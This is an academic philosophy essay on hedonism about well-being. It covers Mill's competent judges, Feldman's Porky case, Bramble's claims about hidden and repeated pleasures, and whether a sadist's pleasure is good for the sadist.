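The independent test helps Mill, but it might not have, and 79 per cent is still short of "all or almost all". The last rule always gives 100 per cent, even if 99 of the hundred prefer drinking. Someone who thinks drinking is the better pleasure could use the same rule to support that view, by ruling that anyone who prefers opera has lost the capacity to enjoy a night of drinking.

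The Pomona College notes record a student's suspicion that Mill is "cheating" in this way. Mill could answer that he is predicting that people who choose the lower pleasure will turn out to have an undeveloped or damaged capacity for the higher one. The prediction is easier to test because he thinks people lose this capacity before they begin to prefer the lower pleasure. He would be wrong about Ruth, for example, if she still wept at Verdi in the year she began to prefer the pub.

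People who prefer opera must also pass the test. Crisp quotes Alan Ryan's remark that a philosopher who is "a half-hearted sensualist" cannot judge the attractions of a debauched life. Crisp replies that many philosophers he knows plainly enjoy physical pleasures as well, but he thinks Mill may have been half-hearted about them. Miller likewise notes that Mill played little as a child and may not have been fully competent to judge some bodily pleasures.

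Even a careful test for choosing judges can be circular. Crisp says that a competent judge must have enjoyed a pleasure "properly and to the right extent". He rightly excludes a reader who enjoys Hegel only because it brings back memories of a beautiful lecturer. But he also excludes someone who enjoys Hegel only enough to prefer it to staring out of the window, and this person may have understood Hegel perfectly and still found the pleasure slight. If we exclude people for not enjoying Hegel enough, we have already decided how good the pleasure of reading Hegel is. A safer test would require judges to understand what they read and let them report how much they enjoy it.

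Saunders thinks that Mill never meant to prove that people prefer higher pleasures. Critics such as Carlyle already believed that poetry was better than push-pin, and Mill wanted to show them that a hedonist could agree. On this reading, it matters less whether Mill chose his judges fairly, but then he has no argument against someone who, like Bentham, doubts that poetry is better.

### Do the judges discover quality or create it?

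The judges' preference for one pleasure over another might be *evidence* that it is better, or it might be what *makes* it better, as a vote makes someone a club's president. According to Saunders, Elijah Millgram reads Mill in the second way, but most commentators prefer the first. Crisp points out that Mill also relies on experienced people to say which of two pains is worse, and nobody thinks a pain is worse because they say so.

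If the judges' verdicts are only evidence, they can be wrong. Crisp defends Mill's rule that the majority decides, arguing that a majority is more likely to be right than a minority. That depends on how reliable the judges are. If three judges decide independently and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the majority has about a 78 per cent chance. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, perhaps because they share a prejudice against drinking, the majority's chance falls to about 35 per cent.

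Choosing the judges for their preferences would make this evidence worthless, like a drug trial that counted only the patients who recovered. Even if we choose the judges fairly, treating their preferences only as evidence does not answer Feldman's complaint. We can learn from them *that* opera is a better pleasure, but not what they have detected or why it should matter.

If the judges' preference makes a pleasure better, this mystery disappears, because higher quality consists in being preferred by people who know both pleasures. But their preference then looks arbitrary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the judges with the gods in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates argues that the gods love what is pious because it is pious, so their love cannot make it pious. Likewise, if the judges have a good reason to prefer opera, that reason seems to be what makes opera better. Without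 such a reason, it is hard to see why their preference should determine how good an evening in the pub is for Ruth, who does not prefer opera.

On this second view, choosing judges by their preferences would make the definition itself circular. A higher pleasure would be one that competent judges prefer, and a competent judge would be someone who prefers higher pleasures. We could consistently say that opera is higher and opera lovers are competent, or that drinking is higher and drinkers are competent. The definition of a good pleasure as one that leads to more good pleasure is circular in the same way.

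### Judges who prefer for moral reasons

Gibbs (1986), in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, takes Mill to hold that only the feelings and judgment of experienced people can measure the quality or quantity of a pleasure. But people's feelings about an evening's drinking include more than how much they enjoyed it. Suppose one judge prefers opera because the last act gives her a joy that drinking never has. Another enjoys drinking just as much as opera but thinks it wrong to spend money on drink while others go hungry. Mill's test rightly excludes the second judge's preference because that judge, unlike the first, is comparing ways of spending money rather than pleasures.

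Moral beliefs can also change the pleasure itself. A man who feels guilty in the pub may enjoy his beer less, and if he prefers opera for that reason, his preference reflects a real difference in enjoyment. But this is a difference in amount, which Bentham could have counted, and it is not evidence about the pleasure of drinkers who feel no guilt.

Mill explains the judges' preference by their sense of dignity, which is harder to classify, and he does not set it aside as he does moral obligation. Green replied that someone who refuses a way of life as undignified is judging its worth apart from the pleasure in it. On Green's view, the judges enjoy using their higher faculties because they think doing so is valuable, so the value cannot come from the enjoyment.

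Mill could answer that living up to one's sense of dignity is itself pleasant, since he treats that sense as part of happiness. We could test this by asking the judges for their reasons. Pomona College's notes predict that many would say a pleasure is better because it involves the intellect and intellectual activity is good. They may be right about what makes a life go well, but they are counting intellectual activity as a good in addition to the pleasure it brings. Counting their votes would mean relying on people who reject hedonism. If Mill excludes them, he will have to ask the remaining judges again, and he can't assume that most will still prefer opera.

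## Whether better pleasures simply feel better or more varied

Mill ran into trouble because he held that one pleasure could be better than another of the same size. A hedonist can avoid this by saying that the pleasures of opera, friendship and learning are better than those of drink because they are greater. Bentham could have agreed, so the claim is consistent with hedonism. But it is a surprising claim about what people feel, since drink and sex seem about as pleasant as anything.

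### Porky's life in the pigsty

Fred Feldman imagines a man called Porky who spends all his time in a pigsty, engaged in obscene sexual activities. He greatly enjoys this for many years. He has no human friends, no other pleasures and no interesting knowledge. But the pigs never injure him, he catches no diseases, and he is never lonely or bored.

The case resembles Moore's heaven of bestial pleasures, but Feldman is asking about one man's life, whereas Moore was asking how good a world would be. Bramble (2016) sets out the argument against hedonism in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*.

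1. If hedonism is true, someone who lived as Porky does could be very well off by ordinary human standards.
2. Nobody who lived as Porky does could be very well off by those standards.
3. Therefore hedonism is false.

The second premise seems true to Bramble however long Porky lives. The argument is about a whole life, so someone could accept it and still think each afternoon in the pigsty does Porky a little good.

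The case also mixes two things, Porky's base pleasures and his lack of nearly everything else. Van der Deijl (2018), in *Is pleasure all that is good about experience?*, suggests that people are reacting to Porky's lack of human compassion and respect. We can check this by imagining that Porky visits the pigs only at weekends and spends the week with a loving family and a good library. Many people would find the weekends just as disgusting but be much less sure that his life was going badly for him.

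Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, rejects the second premise. On this view, Porky's life ranks high in well-being but low on other scales, such as dignity, virtue and achievement, and we mistake its low rank on those scales for low well-being. The mistake would be natural, since we rarely have to judge a life on one scale alone.

Other cases are harder to explain this way. Van der Deijl points out that some people with Alzheimer's disease get "stuck" on joyful emotions, and may at times feel much more pleasure than most people. Their families still think the illness is bad for the patient, and surely not because it has made the patient less virtuous. Heathwood could say that the families are grieving lost dignity or achievement, but most would say they are sorry for the person.

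### Pleasures that escape notice

Bramble finds it too hard to believe that Porky is well off, and rejects the first premise instead. Bramble gives two reasons why a hedonist can say that Porky's life is poor. The first is that Porky's pleasures are less pleasant than they seem.

This depends on a distinction between having a pleasure and being aware of it. Bramble borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Haybron, in which you live with a whining refrigerator and eventually stop hearing it. When the compressor stops, you notice the silence and your headache, and realise the noise had been spoiling your day. You were having an unpleasant experience without knowing it, and perhaps people can have pleasant ones without knowing it too.

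An "intense" pleasure might therefore be one that is hard to miss, or one that is highly pleasant. Bramble thinks that bodily pleasures are often hard to miss and that we wrongly take them to be the most pleasant. Three things make a pleasure easier to notice:

- It is in a particular part of the body, instead of spreading through the whole of a person's experience.
- It comes on suddenly, instead of building up slowly.
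- It leaves the person free to attend to it, instead of absorbing them in something else.

An orgasm meets all three conditions. The pleasure of a long friendship usually meets none of them. Neither does the pleasure of reading a great novel, because readers have to stop following the story to examine their enjoyment. Bramble concludes that there may be far more pleasure in love, learning and art than we find when we look for it.

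This explains how we could overlook a large pleasure, but we could overlook a small one for the same reasons. The contentment of living in a tidy house also spreads through experience, builds slowly and is hard to attend to, but it is probably mild. Bramble needs evidence that the part we miss is large.

You found out how bad the refrigerator's noise was when it stopped, so perhaps people find out how pleasant someone's company was when that person goes away. Many do say afterwards that they had not known how happy they were. This gives Bramble some support, but they may be noticing the new pain of loneliness rather than the absence of an old pleasure.

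Introspection can also miss pains. Haybron mentions people who learn they are tense only when they get a massage. If scholars can be too absorbed in their work to notice their pleasure, they can miss the strain too.

In the student essay *Avoiding the Swine*, Choi objects that people often want sex and drugs more than slower pleasures, which would be odd if the slower ones were more pleasant. Bramble has a good answer in Sidgwick's point that the strength of an urge is a poor measure of pleasure.

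Even if Bramble is right about hidden pleasure, he needs a second reason, because hidden pleasure can't explain why Porky's life seems poor *however long it lasts*. Suppose an hour of good conversation contains 30 units of pleasure, 20 of them unnoticed, and an hour in the pigsty contains 10. Three hours in the pigsty then contain as much pleasure as one hour of conversation, and we can imagine Porky living long enough to catch up, as the oyster did with Haydn.

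### Counting only new pleasures

Bramble's second reason is that Porky's pleasures lack variety. He claims that purely repeated pleasures, which bring nothing new in kind or degree of pleasantness into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to that person's lifetime well-being. He also claims that bodily pleasures soon become repetitive, while the pleasures of love, learning and art do not.

The second part is easier to believe. Getting to know one friend feels different from getting to know another. Learning algebra feels different from learning to ride a bicycle, and enjoying Hitchcock's *Vertigo* feels different from enjoying Kubrick's *2001*. Sex and sunbathing also feel different from each other, but Bramble thinks that more of either quickly becomes repetitive.

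Heathwood objected, in correspondence that Bramble quotes, that Porky's life could be more varied. He could do different things with the pigs, travel from farm to farm, move on to other animals, and add bondage equipment and drugs, all without getting bored, addicted or depressed. Bramble accepts that this might add a few new kinds of pleasure but doubts it would add many. Porky does not care about the pigs as individuals or about the beauty of the scenery, and he is learning nothing, so a new farm mostly gives him the same pleasure.

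Whether that is right depends on how finely we divide pleasures into kinds. If *Vertigo* and *2001* give different kinds of pleasure, it is not obvious why two very different drugs would not. Choi objects that Bramble never says how many kinds of pleasure are enough. Bramble doesn't need a threshold, since a life can be more or less varied, but he does need a way to count kinds without tacitly relying on which pleasures we respect. Food is a difficult case because a greedy man with a good palate might enjoy thousands of dishes that all taste different, and these are clearly bodily pleasures.

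The claim that repeated pleasures add nothing is much more radical. Bramble gives no formula for totals, but holds that one life is better than another in some respect if it contains a kind of pleasure that the other lacks, or contains the same kind to a higher degree. A simple way to quantify this is to count each kind of pleasure once, at its strongest. The table compares this method with a plain sum for some invented lives.

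| Life | Kinds of pleasure | Number of pleasures | Units in each | Plain sum | Each kind counted once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porky | 2 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 20 |
| Porky, living ten times as long | 2 | 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 | 20 |
| Heathwood's varied Porky | 30 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 | 300 |
| A teacher with friends and books | 400 | 2,000 | 12 | 24,000 | 4,800 |
| Someone who tries everything once | 500 | 500 | 12 | 6,000 | 6,000 |

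Porky is far ahead of the teacher when we simply add up their pleasures, but far behind when we count each kind only once. Counted this way, Porky also gains nothing by living longer. Bramble wanted this result, but hidden pleasure could not produce it. Even the varied Porky stays well behind the teacher.

But the last row is a problem, because the person who tries everything once has a quarter as many pleasures as the teacher, all of the same strength, and still ranks higher. The teacher's second reading of a favourite novel counts only if it gives a new kind of pleasure or a stronger one.

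### The daily coffee

Bramble considers Mary, who enjoys a cup of coffee every morning. If each cup gives her 3 units of pleasure, the sum over 40 years is about 43,800 units. If we count the pleasure only once, the total is 3, and every cup after the first seems to have been worth nothing to her.

Bramble replies that many of Mary's pleasures are less repetitive than they look. She may come to appreciate coffee more deeply, or drink it in a new café or with old friends who have something new to talk about. Bramble also thinks that repeated pleasures can be very useful, because they relax us, wake us up and keep us going until something new comes along.

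Both points are true of most coffee, but they need not be true of every cup. Suppose Mary is dying and will not live until lunchtime. A nurse brings her the usual coffee, and she enjoys it as much as she always has. It is not new, and there is no time for it to lead to anything else. Bramble's view implies that the coffee does her no good at all, which seems plainly wrong.

A more modest proposal is that repeated pleasures count for less, rather than for nothing. This doesn't help much, because Porky's total will stay below some limit however long he lives only if the value of each further pleasure shrinks towards zero. A long enough run of Mary's coffees would then also end in cups worth almost nothing.

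Bramble clarifies in *Passé Pains* that Mary benefits from her life as a whole containing some pleasure of this kind, rather than from the first cup being valuable and the second worthless. This avoids the odd claim that an earlier cup took away the value of a later one. It also means that if Mary drinks only two identical cups in her life, she would lose nothing by missing either one, though she would lose something by missing both.

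### Why would novelty matter to a hedonist?

Van der Deijl asks why only *some* pleasure would matter if pleasure is the only thing that matters. The pleasure Mary gets from two of her cups may feel exactly the same, so nothing about that pleasure explains why having both cups is no better than having one.

Bramble answers that hedonists can judge a pleasure's value by more than how pleasant it is, as long as they respect the experience requirement. This requirement holds that nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting what their experiences are like. Bramble defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off in every respect. Hedonists can therefore count variety as adding value, because it depends entirely on which pleasures a person has felt.

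Bramble's view is consistent, as Fletcher showed that Mill's can be. But a rule that counted only the pleasures someone had felt an odd number of times would be consistent too, so we still need a reason to think that novelty makes pleasures better. In an earlier paper that van der Deijl quotes, Bramble compares pleasure with colour. A tiny Jackson Pollock in many bright colours is more colourful than a huge Rothko in one or two drab ones, and adding more of the same drab paint would not make the Rothko more colourful. Perhaps a life can be rich in pleasure in the same way.

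Van der Deijl replies that a meal of many small dishes that all taste merely fine may be a better experience than a plate of your favourite food, but not a more pleasant one. If the varied meal is better, variety must be good for us in addition to pleasure. Van der Deijl accepts this and gives up hedonism for a view on which novelty, compassion and beauty in our experiences also make our lives better.

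A hedonist who wants to simply add up pleasures can say that variety matters because it prevents boredom. It does so for most people, which explains why we value it so much. Bramble agrees that variety has this use, but can't accept it as the full explanation of why variety matters, because Feldman's Porky never gets bored.

### Pains that repeat

Bramble holds that repeated pleasures add nothing to a life. Timmerman and Pereira (2019), in *Non-Repeatable Hedonism Is False*, argue that this view faces a dilemma about repeated pains. If repeated pains do make a life worse, they argue, the view treats pleasures and pains differently, which is deeply implausible and leads to implausible advice about how to maximise well-being. If repeated pains don't make a life worse, the view implies that a life of eternal pleasure can be just as good for someone as a life of eternal suffering.

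Suppose that each repetition of a pain makes a life worse, but repeating a pleasure adds nothing. Someone who has the same 10-unit pleasure and the same 1-unit twinge every day for 10,000 days gains 10 units from the pleasure and loses 10,000 to the twinge, so a delightful life with a slight ache would count as a terrible one.

Now suppose that repeated pains don't count either. One person has a minute of pain and then an eternity of an equally strong pleasure. Another has a minute of that pleasure and then an eternity of that pain. Each life contains one kind of pleasure and one kind of pain, so the two lives are equally good.

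Timmerman and Pereira think Bramble can answer them only by giving up the claim about repetition. That would remove the most distinctive part of the view and its reply to the objection about base pleasures.

In *Passé Pains*, Bramble treats pains the same way as pleasures and argues that a pain that is just more of the same is no longer bad in itself. Bramble's evidence is that people often stop minding familiar pains. Regular blood donors aren't bothered by the needle, frequent flyers keep reading during turbulence, and after years of meditation a monk may feel pain without being troubled by it. Bramble thinks these people have realised that such pains no longer harm them.

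A simpler explanation is that the pains do little harm because the people don't mind them. To decide between the two explanations, we need a repeated pain that the person minds as much as ever. Suppose a man has a hundred migraines, each exactly like the first and just as hateful to him. On Bramble's view, a drug that prevented all but one would do him no good except through its other effects.

Bramble warns that when we imagine such cases we tend to add other harms, such as despair at yet another attack or the loss of pleasures the man might have had. We can remove both by supposing that he forgets each migraine when it ends, and that each one replaces an hour in which he would have felt nothing in particular. It still seems clear that the drug would spare him ninety-nine hours of misery, and that this would be good for him. I think this case is stronger than anything Bramble says for the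 claim about repetition.

### What brain scans can settle

Brain research may help show whether high and low pleasures differ. Over several decades, scientists have found that food, sex, addictive drugs, music, art and the company of loved ones produce similar activity in an overlapping set of brain regions. These include the orbitofrontal cortex, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex near the front of the brain, and deeper structures such as the nucleus accumbens. One interpretation is that the brain compares all pleasures on a common scale, which would help an animal choose between eating and looking after its young.

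More recent work on music is consistent with this. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (2025), people rated their pleasure from moment to moment as they listened, and activity in the same three frontal regions rose and fell with the ratings. People who beforehand had more opioid receptors available in the regions the researchers had selected also tended to show stronger pleasure-related responses in several areas. The experiment did not compare music with food, sex or friendship, so it supports the idea of a shared system only when combined with other studies.

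If one brain system makes both lemonade and Mozart pleasant, it is harder to believe that they are pleasant in two different ways. This is some evidence against Mill, but it isn't decisive, because two pleasures could use different cells within the same region, and thought might change what a pleasure feels like.

The evidence is less relevant to Bramble's claim about hidden pleasure. A shared system can respond strongly to one thing and weakly to another. The music experiment also could not have found pleasures that people overlook, because the researchers used the listeners' own ratings to identify the relevant brain activity.

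The idea that the brain adds the same pleasantness to different experiences is more awkward for the claim about variety, because Bramble counts only what is new in pleasantness. If the idea is right, *Vertigo* and *2001* may be very different to watch without differing in pleasantness, and the second film would add nothing unless it was more pleasant than the first. Bramble needs pleasantness itself to come in many varieties, as red comes in scarlet and crimson.

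A brain scan couldn't settle whether Mary's last coffee is good for her. Even if we knew everything happening in her brain, and knew that the pleasure was exactly like the one she had the day before, we could still disagree about whether it adds anything to her life.

### New and absorbing cruelty

Bramble offers a hedonist some reasons to think that a life made up of crude pleasures like Porky's would be poor. But cruel pleasures need not be crude. The man who forges letters to torment a colleague has a pleasure that has no particular place in his body, builds slowly, and requires him to think about her rather than his own enjoyment. By Bramble's three tests, he may be enjoying himself even more than he realises.

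A tormentor's pleasure need not be repetitive. Bramble thinks love is varied because every person is different, but the same is true of victims, so a tormentor who studies each one closely could find something new each time.

If new types of pleasure are what make a life better, a kind woman who has never enjoyed hurting anyone is missing one. The first time she enjoyed being cruel would add to her lifetime well-being, while another evening with an old friend might add nothing in itself.

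## Whether a sadist's pleasure is good for the sadist

A hedonist can criticize crude pleasures for ending badly, being low in quality or soon becoming repetitive, but some cruel pleasures have none of these faults. Otherwise, the hedonist has to accept that cruel pleasures are good for the people who have them, as Bentham did in his footnote on malice. Most people find this very hard to believe, though a few philosophers think it becomes easier once we separate the pleasure from everything that usually comes with it.

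### Two cases that differ in one pleasure

Law (2008), in *Evil Pleasure is Good for You!*, proposes testing whether a pleasure is good for someone by comparing two lives that differ only in that pleasure. Suppose Smith and Jones have identical lives, except that Smith once enjoyed throwing a ball of paper into a bin from across the room. Law thinks Smith is very slightly better off than Jones, whether their lives are otherwise good or bad.

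A life spent only throwing paper into bins would be a poor one, but this doesn't show that Smith's moment of pleasure was worthless. Similarly, a bowl of salt would be a terrible dinner, but a little salt can improve one. Law thinks people make this mistake about cruelty when they argue that, because a life of evil pleasures is not a good life, an evil pleasure does a person no good.

The test works only if the two cases match. Fletcher describes a pair that do not. In one, X plays football with Y for pleasure. In the other, X tortures Y for pleasure, and the net amount of pleasure is greater. Few people would say the torture is better. But the cases differ in what X does and in what Y suffers, so we can learn little about X's pleasure from our reaction.

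In both cases of Fletcher's improved pair, X tortures Y, who suffers 100 units of pain. X gets no pleasure in one case and 50 units in the other. Fletcher adds that X's pleasure doesn't show, because Y might suffer more if they saw it. We can now ask whether those 50 units of pleasure are worth anything.

Fletcher thinks three distractions may still affect our answer:

- **The act is wrong.** It is wrong in both cases, whether or not X's pleasure is good.
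- **X's character is dangerous.** Someone who enjoys torture is likely to hurt other people. When a trait nearly always does harm, we easily slide from thinking it harmful to thinking it bad in itself, and then to thinking the same of the pleasure that goes with it.
- **The pain is needless.** We may be reacting to the fact that Y suffers for nothing.

In the experiments in *Pleasure From Another's Pain*, people judged someone who took pleasure in a serious harm to be immoral and evil, even if that person had only observed the harm. So a reader trying to assess a pleasure may end up assessing the person who has it.

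Fletcher removes the needless pain from the example by imagining two dentists. Each pulls a patient's tooth to prevent toothache later, and both patients suffer the same unavoidable pain. The ordinary dentist feels neither pleasure nor pain at the patient's suffering. The sadistic dentist secretly enjoys it, but still works as painlessly as possible. Fletcher thinks it is not obviously wrong to say that the sadistic dentist's pleasure has final value, but admits that some readers will still prefer the outcome with the ordinary dentist. Even so, if the sadistic dentist's pleasure seems less objectionable than the torturer's, then part of our objection to the torturer's pleasure was about something other than the pleasure itself.

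Fletcher is discussing how good each outcome is, not how well off each dentist is. The claim that the sadistic dentist's pleasure is good *for the dentist* is easier to accept, since someone could believe it and still think the world would be better without that pleasure.

The dentists differ in character as well as in what they feel that afternoon. We could make a closer comparison between the sadistic dentist's afternoon and another when he was too worried about his car to notice the patient's pain, since his character is the same on both days. It seems natural to say that he had a better time at work on the day he enjoyed the patient's pain, though we may wish he hadn't enjoyed it.

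### A sadist alone in the universe

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart (1973) asks us to compare three universes. The first contains a single being, who is delighted by its false belief that others exist and are in torment. The second contains a single being who has the same belief but is filled with sorrow. The third contains no sentient beings. Smart says that the universe with the deluded sadist is the best of the three, because the sadist is happy and there is nobody to harm.

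Smart admits that it is difficult not to feel repelled by the sadist, and explains this by an analogy. If we had been given an electric shock every time we tasted cheese in childhood, we would find cheese disgusting, even though nothing was wrong with the cheese. Similarly, he thinks we have learned to dislike sadism because sadists in our world invariably do harm. If their schemes always backfired and did a great deal of good, he thinks we would feel better disposed towards them.

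Smart also blames language, since we use the word "bad" both for what we dislike in itself and for what we dislike because of its results. We can easily tell the two senses apart when something's results are sometimes good and sometimes bad, but we tend to confuse them when the results are almost always bad, as with sadism. Smart concludes that no pleasure is bad in itself, though he doesn't much mind if others disagree, because everyone has enough practical reasons to oppose sadism.

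The cheese analogy gives us a reason to distrust our disgust, but not to think that the sadist's pleasure is good. It also leaves out the sadist's wish for other people to suffer, which most of us think is bad even when it can have no effect. A critic can therefore say that the deluded sadist's universe contains something bad despite having no victim.

But the critic's point is about the universe, and we can also ask which of the two deluded beings is better off. They are equally mistaken, but one is delighted and the other is miserable. If you could help only one, and cared only about how well each was doing, you would surely help the grieving one. You might also admire that being more, but your admiration would not make it less miserable.

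### Three people near a torture

Law describes a superhero who fights crime and hurts criminals no more than he must, but enjoys hurting them. Law asks us to compare his world with one that is identical except that the superhero takes no pleasure in the criminals' suffering. If the pleasure adds to the superhero's well-being, a utilitarian has to say that the sadist's world is better, which Law finds counterintuitive.

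Law's superhero closely resembles Fletcher's dentist, since both enjoy another person's pain that they have good reason to cause. Yet Fletcher uses the dentist to make it easier to accept that malicious pleasure has value, while Law uses the superhero to show why people resist the idea. Intuitions about which world is better are evidently not very stable.

Law gets a clearer result by asking which of three people near a public torture is better off. A good person sees it and is sickened. A sadist sees it and enjoys it. Another sadist, who would have enjoyed it just as much, walks past without noticing. Law is willing to grant that the good person is the best off, because people who can enjoy torture miss out on so many sources of well-being. But both sadists miss out on these, and the one who walked past did not even "get his day brightened up by watching a spot of torture", so he is worse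 off than the one who watched.

Some invented numbers show how these judgments fit together.

| | Pleasure or pain from the torture | Net pleasure in the rest of life | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good person who is sickened | −5 | 100 | 95 |
| Sadist who watches | +10 | 40 | 50 |
| Sadist who walks past | 0 | 40 | 40 |

A person is much better off as the good person than as either sadist. A hedonist can therefore advise everyone, for their own sake, to avoid becoming a sadist, and still hold that the sadist who watched gained 10 units by doing so.

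Law considers the reply that watching the torture corrupts the sadist, by encouraging his cruelty and leading him further away from virtue and happiness. If he loses 15 units over the rest of his life as a result, his total falls to 35, and he would have done better to walk past. Law answers by supposing that both sadists are so hardened that one more torture makes no difference to their characters. The sadist who watched then loses nothing, and again has the higher total.

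Law grants that many sadists may be like addicts, who get a brief thrill and then a long spell of guilt and self-loathing, but says we have no reason to think all of them are. Even if they were, this would show only that the guilt and self-loathing outweighed the thrill, as a hangover can outweigh the pleasure of drinking.

Law ends by challenging anyone who still thinks the sadist gains nothing. He says the sadist's pleasure does not feel significantly different from the pleasure of good company, a good book or scoring a goal. The only difference, he argues, is that it comes from something immoral, and claiming without further argument that immoral pleasures do a person no good begs the question.

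This is fair to a critic who has no further argument, but Law also assumes that pleasures that feel alike are equally good for the people who have them. Someone who thinks the value of a pleasure depends on its object will not accept this. Still, the comparison of the two sadists relies on our judgment that the one who watched had the better day, not on that assumption.

### Does cruelty destroy self-respect?

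Law also criticises an argument by Geoffrey Scarre, who defends utilitarianism and wants to show that sadists gain nothing from their pleasure. Law summarises it as follows.

1. Self-respect is an essential part of well-being.
2. Nobody can have self-respect without respecting others.
3. Getting satisfaction from sadism involves failing to respect others.
4. Therefore a gain in sadistic satisfaction cannot be a gain in well-being.

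The second premise is doubtful. As Scarre recognises, a racist who thinks that people of other races don't deserve good treatment may abuse them without thinking less of himself, and may even think more of himself. Scarre answers that the racist is deceived about his own happiness. Scarre thinks that if the racist could imagine other people's lives from the inside, he would discover friendship, sympathy and love where he now has only scorn, and would gain a deeper self-respect.

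Law replies that this shows at most that the racist *would be better off* if he changed. The racist may still have a good deal of self-respect from other sources, such as being honest in business and kind to his family. It also doesn't follow that he gains nothing from his cruelty. Law says that Scarre has confused the question of what sort of person it is best for us to be with the question of which satisfactions benefit us as we are. For example, a man who would be happier if he learned French may still enjoy a film in English.

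The conclusion is also too strong for the premises. Even if nobody can have a good life without self-respect and the sadist has none, he would still be better off if a dentist cured his toothache. So a person who lacks something essential to a good life can still gain in other ways. To rule out any gain from sadism, Scarre would need to show that each cruel pleasure takes away at least as much well-being as it adds, which is hard to believe of a sadist who has no self-respect left to lose.

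A hedonist would have trouble using the argument anyway. If self-respect is good for people apart from the pleasure it brings, hedonism is false. If it is good only because of that pleasure, losing it is one more bad consequence of cruelty, of the kind Bentham already allowed for.

### Why we resent a gloating enemy

Some philosophers have thought that the pleasure makes malice worse. C. D. Broad, quoted in Goldstein's *Pleasure, Pain, and Emotion* (1979), defined malice as thinking with pleasure about someone's undeserved misfortune. He thought it plainly a bad state of mind, "not merely in spite of, but because of, its pleasantness".

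Goldstein agrees that malice is bad, but thinks the bad part is the attitude. It would be evil for a father to want his son to die an unnatural death, even if the thought gave him no pleasure. When someone does take pleasure in another person's misfortune, the pleasure reveals the bad attitude, but there is still something good in how it feels.

Goldstein's best argument is about punishment. We punish people with fines, prison and pain, not with money or delicious meals, because a punishment has to be bad for the person who receives it. So even if it is good that a criminal suffers, the suffering is bad for the criminal. Goldstein thinks undeserved pleasure works the same way. Many Americans were annoyed that people convicted over Watergate made money from their memoirs, and they were annoyed because money is good to have.

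Goldstein applies this to malice. In a heated argument, we hate to see that our opponent enjoys making us miserable. Our opponent deserves to suffer for wishing us ill and is benefiting instead, which he calls a double dose of injustice. This complaint would make no sense if the pleasure were worth nothing to our opponent, because then our opponent would not be benefiting.

Unfairness seems to explain only part of our annoyance at a gloating opponent. Suppose your opponent were getting just as much pleasure from an ice cream instead. If all you minded was that an undeserving person was having a nice time, the ice cream should annoy you equally. Most people would mind the gloating more, so part of the annoyance must be about the attitude. Neither part suggests that the pleasure is bad for the person who has it, and the part about unfairness suggests that it is good for them.

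In *Pleasure and pain* (1989), Goldstein goes further and defends the principle that all pleasure is good in itself and all pain bad in itself. But he had earlier defined pleasure partly by its goodness, and a critic of malicious pleasures need not accept that definition. The argument about unfairness is stronger because it starts from a feeling the critic probably shares.

### Adding more spectators

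The best-known objection to counting sadistic pleasures is that a large enough crowd's pleasure could outweigh the victim's pain. Suppose a torture causes the victim 1,000 units of pain and gives each sadistic spectator 2 units of pleasure. The total is −800 with 100 spectators, zero with 500, and positive with any more. On this way of counting, each additional spectator makes the outcome better, though most of us think a larger crowd makes it more horrible.

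Law thinks people find it repugnant to count the spectators' pleasure at all, whether there is one spectator or 501. The crowd only makes it more obvious that the pleasure is being counted. A utilitarian could reply that no real crowd enjoys itself enough to outweigh the pain of torture, but Law thinks this doesn't address the objection.

This is a serious problem for utilitarians, but a hedonist about well-being need not add up everyone's pleasure. A hedonist could say that each spectator gains 2 units but that these gains don't make the torture less bad, perhaps because a fair social total would leave out malicious pleasures. Law points out that the problem would disappear for utilitarians if sadistic pleasure did not benefit the sadist. That gives them a motive to believe it doesn't, but no evidence that they are right.

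### Good for the sadist, or good for the world

Most reactions to sadistic pleasure that seem to count against hedonism about well-being are not about well-being.

| Reaction | What it is evidence about |
|---|---|
| The sadist ought not to have done that. | Whether the act was right |
| The sadist's enjoyment makes things no better. | How good the outcome is |
| It is unfair that the sadist had a good time. | What the sadist deserves |
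| I would hate to be a person like that. | The sadist's whole life and character |
| The sadist is no better off for having enjoyed it. | The sadist's well-being |

Only the claim that the sadist is no better off directly contradicts hedonism about well-being. Someone can have all the other reactions and still consistently agree with Law about the two sadists.

A critic's best example may be one in which we care about the sadist. Suppose his mother loves him and cannot stop the torture. She might well hope, for his sake, that he walks past without noticing it. If so, she seems to think the pleasure would do him no good.

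But she has other reasons to hope that he walks past. She may fear that watching will make him worse, or she may want him to be a good person as well as a happy one. We can remove the first reason by supposing she knows he is too hardened to change. The second is harder to remove, because people who love someone rarely want only one thing for them. If she still hopes that he walks past, and is sure she is thinking only of how well his life goes for him, she disagrees with Law. Some thoughtful people probably would, so the comparison of the two sadists is good evidence for the hedonist's view, but not proof.

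### Do people call a wrongdoer happy?

Philosophers have often appealed to what everyone would say about the happiness of wicked people, and psychologists have tested these claims by asking people. Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues (2017), in *True Happiness*, described characters who felt good, rarely felt bad and were highly satisfied with their lives. Some lived morally good lives, such as a nurse who cared for sick children. Others had the same feelings but lived morally bad lives, such as a nurse who killed sick children. People then rated how far they agreed that the character was happy, from 1 to 7.

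In one version of the first study, each person read about one character. The average rating was 6.34 for the good characters and 5.44 for the bad ones. In another, each person read about a good character and a bad one, and could see that the two characters differed only morally. The average was 6.48 for the good characters and 5.63 for the bad ones. The researchers left out anyone who denied that the characters had the feelings described. Academics who studied happiness gave the same pattern of answers as everyone else.

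One explanation is that people don't like to say nice things about bad people. If so, they should be most reluctant to call the worst people happy. But when 201 people each read about either a shallow liar or a violent white supremacist, the white supremacist got the higher average happiness rating, 5.74 to 5.23.

Another explanation is that people do not believe a wicked person could feel so good. To test this, the researchers asked some people whether the character "is happy" and others whether the character "feels good". Good characters scored 6.59 on happiness and bad ones 5.87, but their scores on feeling good were almost the same, at 6.60 and 6.57. Phillips and colleagues conclude that being happy, as people ordinarily understand it, is partly a matter of living a morally good life.

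Even if they are right, this is weak evidence against hedonism. The bad characters' average ratings in these studies were mostly well above the midpoint of 4, so people still tended to call them happy, though less so. Also, "happy" may not mean "well off". If the ordinary word "happy" is partly a word of moral praise, people can refuse to apply it to a murderer without thinking his life is going badly for him.

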